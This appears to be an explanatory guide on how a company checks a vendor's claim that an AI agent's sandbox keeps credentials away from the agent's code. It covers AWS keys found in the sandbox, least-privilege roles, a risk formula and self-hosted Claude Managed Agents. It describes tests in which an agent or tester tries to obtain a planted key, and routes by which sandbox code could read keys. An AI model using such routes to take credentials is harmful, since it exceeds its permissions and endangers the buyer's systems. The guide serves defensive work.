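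Podwright explains that its broker can insert a token into a request but can't produce AWS signatures. So when a customer connects AWS, the broker gives the tool temporary keys that last an hour. The website's sentence is true of the demonstration but not of Larkfield's configuration. This could easily be an honest mistake, since the sentence may be older than the AWS connection. Larkfield would have missed the discrepancy if it had tested only the demonstration or searched for credentials only between calls.

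*Control 1.29* also includes a place to record known limitations that someone has accepted and signed for. Larkfield records the dummy password there, because Podwright's claim never covered secrets in settings. Larkfield can't record the AWS keys there, because they contradict the claim. Podwright must either fix the fault or withdraw that part of the claim.

### Limiting permissions

Larkfield next assumes that the whole claim is false and asks what an attacker could do with every credential that Podwright holds. The AWS role is the most dangerous, because Podwright's set-up guide recommended a broad read-only policy that let the role read every file in Larkfield's cloud storage, including customers' delivery records. Podwright doesn't need those records to diagnose a cluster, so Larkfield replaces the policy with one that only lets the role describe machines and load balancers.

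Larkfield creates an account in the cluster for Podwright alone. The account can read pods, logs, events and deployments in the divisions of the cluster that the agent will investigate. It can't read Kubernetes Secrets, the objects designed to hold passwords and keys. It also can't run commands inside a pod, where an application's own credentials are often readable. Larkfield checks the result with `kubectl auth can-i --list`, which lists an account's permissions.

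The dummy password also suggests moving real passwords out of a deployment's settings, because anyone who can read those settings can read a password written there in plain text. Larkfield moves its real passwords into Secrets, which the agent's account can't read. This protects them whether or not Podwright's filter recognises them, though an application could still print a password in its log.

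### Low stakes and high stakes

The same evidence can justify one deployment and not another. Let q be the probability that the agent's code can still obtain a credential, u the chance that someone exploits this within a year, L the resulting loss, and B the agent's yearly value. On average, the purchase is worthwhile if:

q × u × L < B

The highest acceptable value of q is therefore B / (u × L). Larkfield guesses that u is 5% and considers two deployments, one of them with both the old and new permissions:

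| | Test cluster | Production, old permissions | Production, new permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly value (B) | $15,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Loss if exploited (L) | $20,000 | $10 million | $4 million |
| Highest acceptable q | Over 100% | 12% | 30% |

For the test cluster, the limit is above 100%, so buying Podwright would be worthwhile even if Larkfield knew that the agent could obtain a key. The stakes are low only because the cluster contains no customer data and no credentials for other systems. Larkfield checks this first, then immediately buys Podwright for that cluster.

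Larkfield needs more evidence before using the agent in production. Before testing, it thought there was a 30% chance of a flaw. After finding one, it trusts the rest of the design less and puts the chance of another at 50%. By the formula for clean test results, a clean result lowers this to 33% if the tests would catch half of such flaws, and to 9% if they would catch nine in ten. Larkfield's own tests took an afternoon, and it has no reason to think they would catch more than half. A 33% chance of another flaw is too high for production, even with the new permissions.

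Larkfield therefore postpones the production deployment and sets two conditions. Podwright must sign AWS requests in its broker, so that the keys stay out of the sandbox. An independent tester must then spend several days trying to obtain a planted key, using a capable agent. If Podwright makes the change and the tester cannot obtain the key, Larkfield will buy, with the new permissions in place.

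The least certain number in this calculation is u, because nobody has good data on how often attackers exploit such flaws. If u were 10%, the limits for production would fall to 6% and 15%. The stronger test's expected result of 9% would then be acceptable only with the new permissions. A company that couldn't survive a $4 million loss should also demand more than a favourable average.

### When to check again

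A test result should have an expiry date, as AgentSpec's proof records can. Larkfield's results expire after a year for the test cluster and would expire after three months for production. In AgentSpec, an exception can also have an expiry date, along with a reason and the name of the person or team that approved it. The expiry date keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent because everyone has forgotten it.

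Some events, such as changes by the vendor, should prompt a new test before the scheduled date. The contract's notice clause covers these changes. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic began letting customers of Claude Managed Agents use command-line tools with placeholders for their keys, an arrangement that a buyer's test in April would not have covered.

The buyer's own changes matter just as much, and no vendor will announce them. Larkfield's failure came from a connection it had switched on itself, so it decides to repeat the search whenever it adds a connection, widens a role or gives the agent access to another part of the cluster. The search takes a few minutes, so Larkfield also schedules it to run weekly with a dummy key in place.

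### Running the sandbox on the buyer's own infrastructure

Since May 2026, Anthropic has let customers of Claude Managed Agents run the sandbox themselves or rent it from another provider. On 12 November it opened a private beta in which they can run the whole service except the model (Anthropic, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026).

| Part | Anthropic hosts everything | Buyer hosts the sandbox | Buyer hosts the service |
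|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Anthropic | Buyer | Buyer |
| Harness and session history | Anthropic | Anthropic | Buyer |
| Credentials for MCP tools | Anthropic | Anthropic | Buyer |
| Model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or a cloud provider |

A buyer who hosts the sandbox can inspect much more of it. They can read the image it is built from, watch its processes and traffic from outside, and check the cloud role attached to it. They can also run a proper positive control by opening a blocked route on a second machine. If Podwright offered self-hosting, Larkfield could have found the AWS keys without asking for permission or relying on the agent to run the search.

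A self-hosted sandbox can still contain credentials. Whether an agent can finish its work "without holding the keys", as VentureBeat describes the arrangement, depends on what the buyer puts in the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, customers who want placeholders in a self-hosted sandbox can run their own proxy to replace them with real credentials. The buyer then operates the credential broker for those tools and has to configure its rules correctly. Some sandbox providers, including Vercel and Cloudflare, offer such a broker.

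The sandbox also needs a new credential, an "environment key", which the worker (the program that collects jobs from Anthropic and runs them) uses to log in. Anthropic's *Security model* advises customers to store this key in a secrets manager, not in environment files. But Anthropic's quick-start instructions tell customers to put it in an environment variable on the machine where the agent's commands run. In the same instructions, Anthropic warns that those commands could read an ordinary Claude API key on that machine. The commands can presumably read the environment key too, unless the worker, which starts them, hides it.

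Amazon's version has a similar weakness. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which each session gets its own microVM and the customer's main Anthropic key never reaches AWS's machines. The environment key is in AWS's secrets store, and the microVM's execution role lets code running in the microVM read it. The agent's commands run there too, so they can probably read the key. Anyone with that key can collect jobs from one queue and return results, which is far less than the main key allows. Anthropic recommends a separate queue for each group of users who don't trust one another.

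*Security model* also lists the duties that move to the buyer, which include hardening the image, restricting egress, replacing leaked keys, and keeping or deleting logs. The buyer also has to delete any copies of the agent's memory that a worker may leave on the buyer's disk if it stops abruptly. Anthropic says it can't inspect the buyer's image or know that a key has leaked. AWS gives these microVMs open internet access by default, so a buyer who doesn't change that setting may have weaker egress limits than before.

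### A critic's objection to "self-hosted"

*US Big Tech Agent Code Sandboxes Are Broken*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that "self-hosted" is an overstatement because it means only that commands run on the customer's hardware. Anthropic still holds the session, decides when there is work, and receives the results. In Amazon's version, the worker shuts down if it can't reach Anthropic. A buyer who inspects only the sandbox's isolation therefore misses what the post calls "the part that decides what the machine does".

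The description is accurate and identifies a risk of delegated use. Anyone who took control of the harness could run commands inside the buyer's network with all the sandbox's permissions. Those permissions matter more than when the sandbox was in Anthropic's data centre, because the sandbox may now be close to internal databases.

But the objection is much weaker when the question is whether the agent's code can read or fetch a credential. That depends on what the sandbox contains and what it can reach. The buyer can now examine both, which is a large part of assessing a claim about credentials.

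The November beta resolves most of the complaint, because the buyer also runs the harness, the queue and the database. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic has no remote access to the buyer's server or logs. The model still runs outside the buyer's network and chooses each tool call. Vonk's *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (2026) points out that every tool result goes to the model's provider, so a password in a log file still leaves the buyer's network if a tool returns it.

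The beta also has the usual limit of a credential broker, which protects only the connections that go through it. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that Anthropic promises to keep credentials out of the sandbox only for MCP tools and "supported API calls", so buyers should check how the agent logs in to anything else. KIberblick adds that the agent's shell has all the worker's permissions, so only the container or virtual machine around the worker restricts what the shell can reach.

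Vonk found a setting that could undermine a buyer's tests, because the buyer may end up running a different model from the one they tested. If a safety filter rejects a request to Anthropic's own API, a different Claude model may answer it, and only the session record shows the switch. Customers can turn the setting off.

Vonk had read the documentation but had not run the beta, and nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a test of it. For now, most of what buyers know about it comes from Anthropic's own claims, which have not been proved.

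### A buyer without security staff

A small company can't do everything that Larkfield did, and it shouldn't try to make up for this by hosting the service itself. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* "strongly" recommends the hosted version to most companies and advises the others to assign engineers to the work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice, but KIberblick also considers Managed Agents a lot of work for small teams to run. Customers in the beta may also have to act within eight hours if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software, according to a headline in The New Stack cited by Owen (2026) in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*.

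A small buyer does better to start with the agent's permissions than with the vendor's evidence, because it controls the permissions completely. It can create a separate account for the agent, allow that account to read logs and events but not Secrets, and confirm the restriction with the `kubectl` command that Larkfield used. A developer can do this in an hour or two, and it limits the damage even if everything the vendor says is false.

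The buyer can then email the vendor to ask which credentials are in the sandbox while a tool runs and what code there can obtain from the metadata service. The vendor can answer clearly in a few sentences, and the buyer should keep the answer. A vendor that replies only with a SOC 2 report hasn't answered the questions.

A buyer can also run a short test by asking the agent, during an ordinary task that uses every connection, to list any credential files it can see and the names of its environment variables, without their values. If the list includes a cloud key, the vendor's claim is false. An answer with no credentials is only weak evidence for the claim, so the buyer should also look for a dated test by an outside researcher and check that the researcher used similar settings.

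If the remaining risk is too high, the company can keep the agent away from its live cluster. An engineer can export the relevant logs, remove any passwords, and give the agent the file. This is slower, and the agent can't look up anything the engineer forgot to include. But the agent needs no credential for the cluster, so the company no longer depends on the vendor's claim to protect one. A small buyer should be especially reluctant to accept a product that works only with an administrator's kubeconfig, because it would rely entirely on isolation it can't check.
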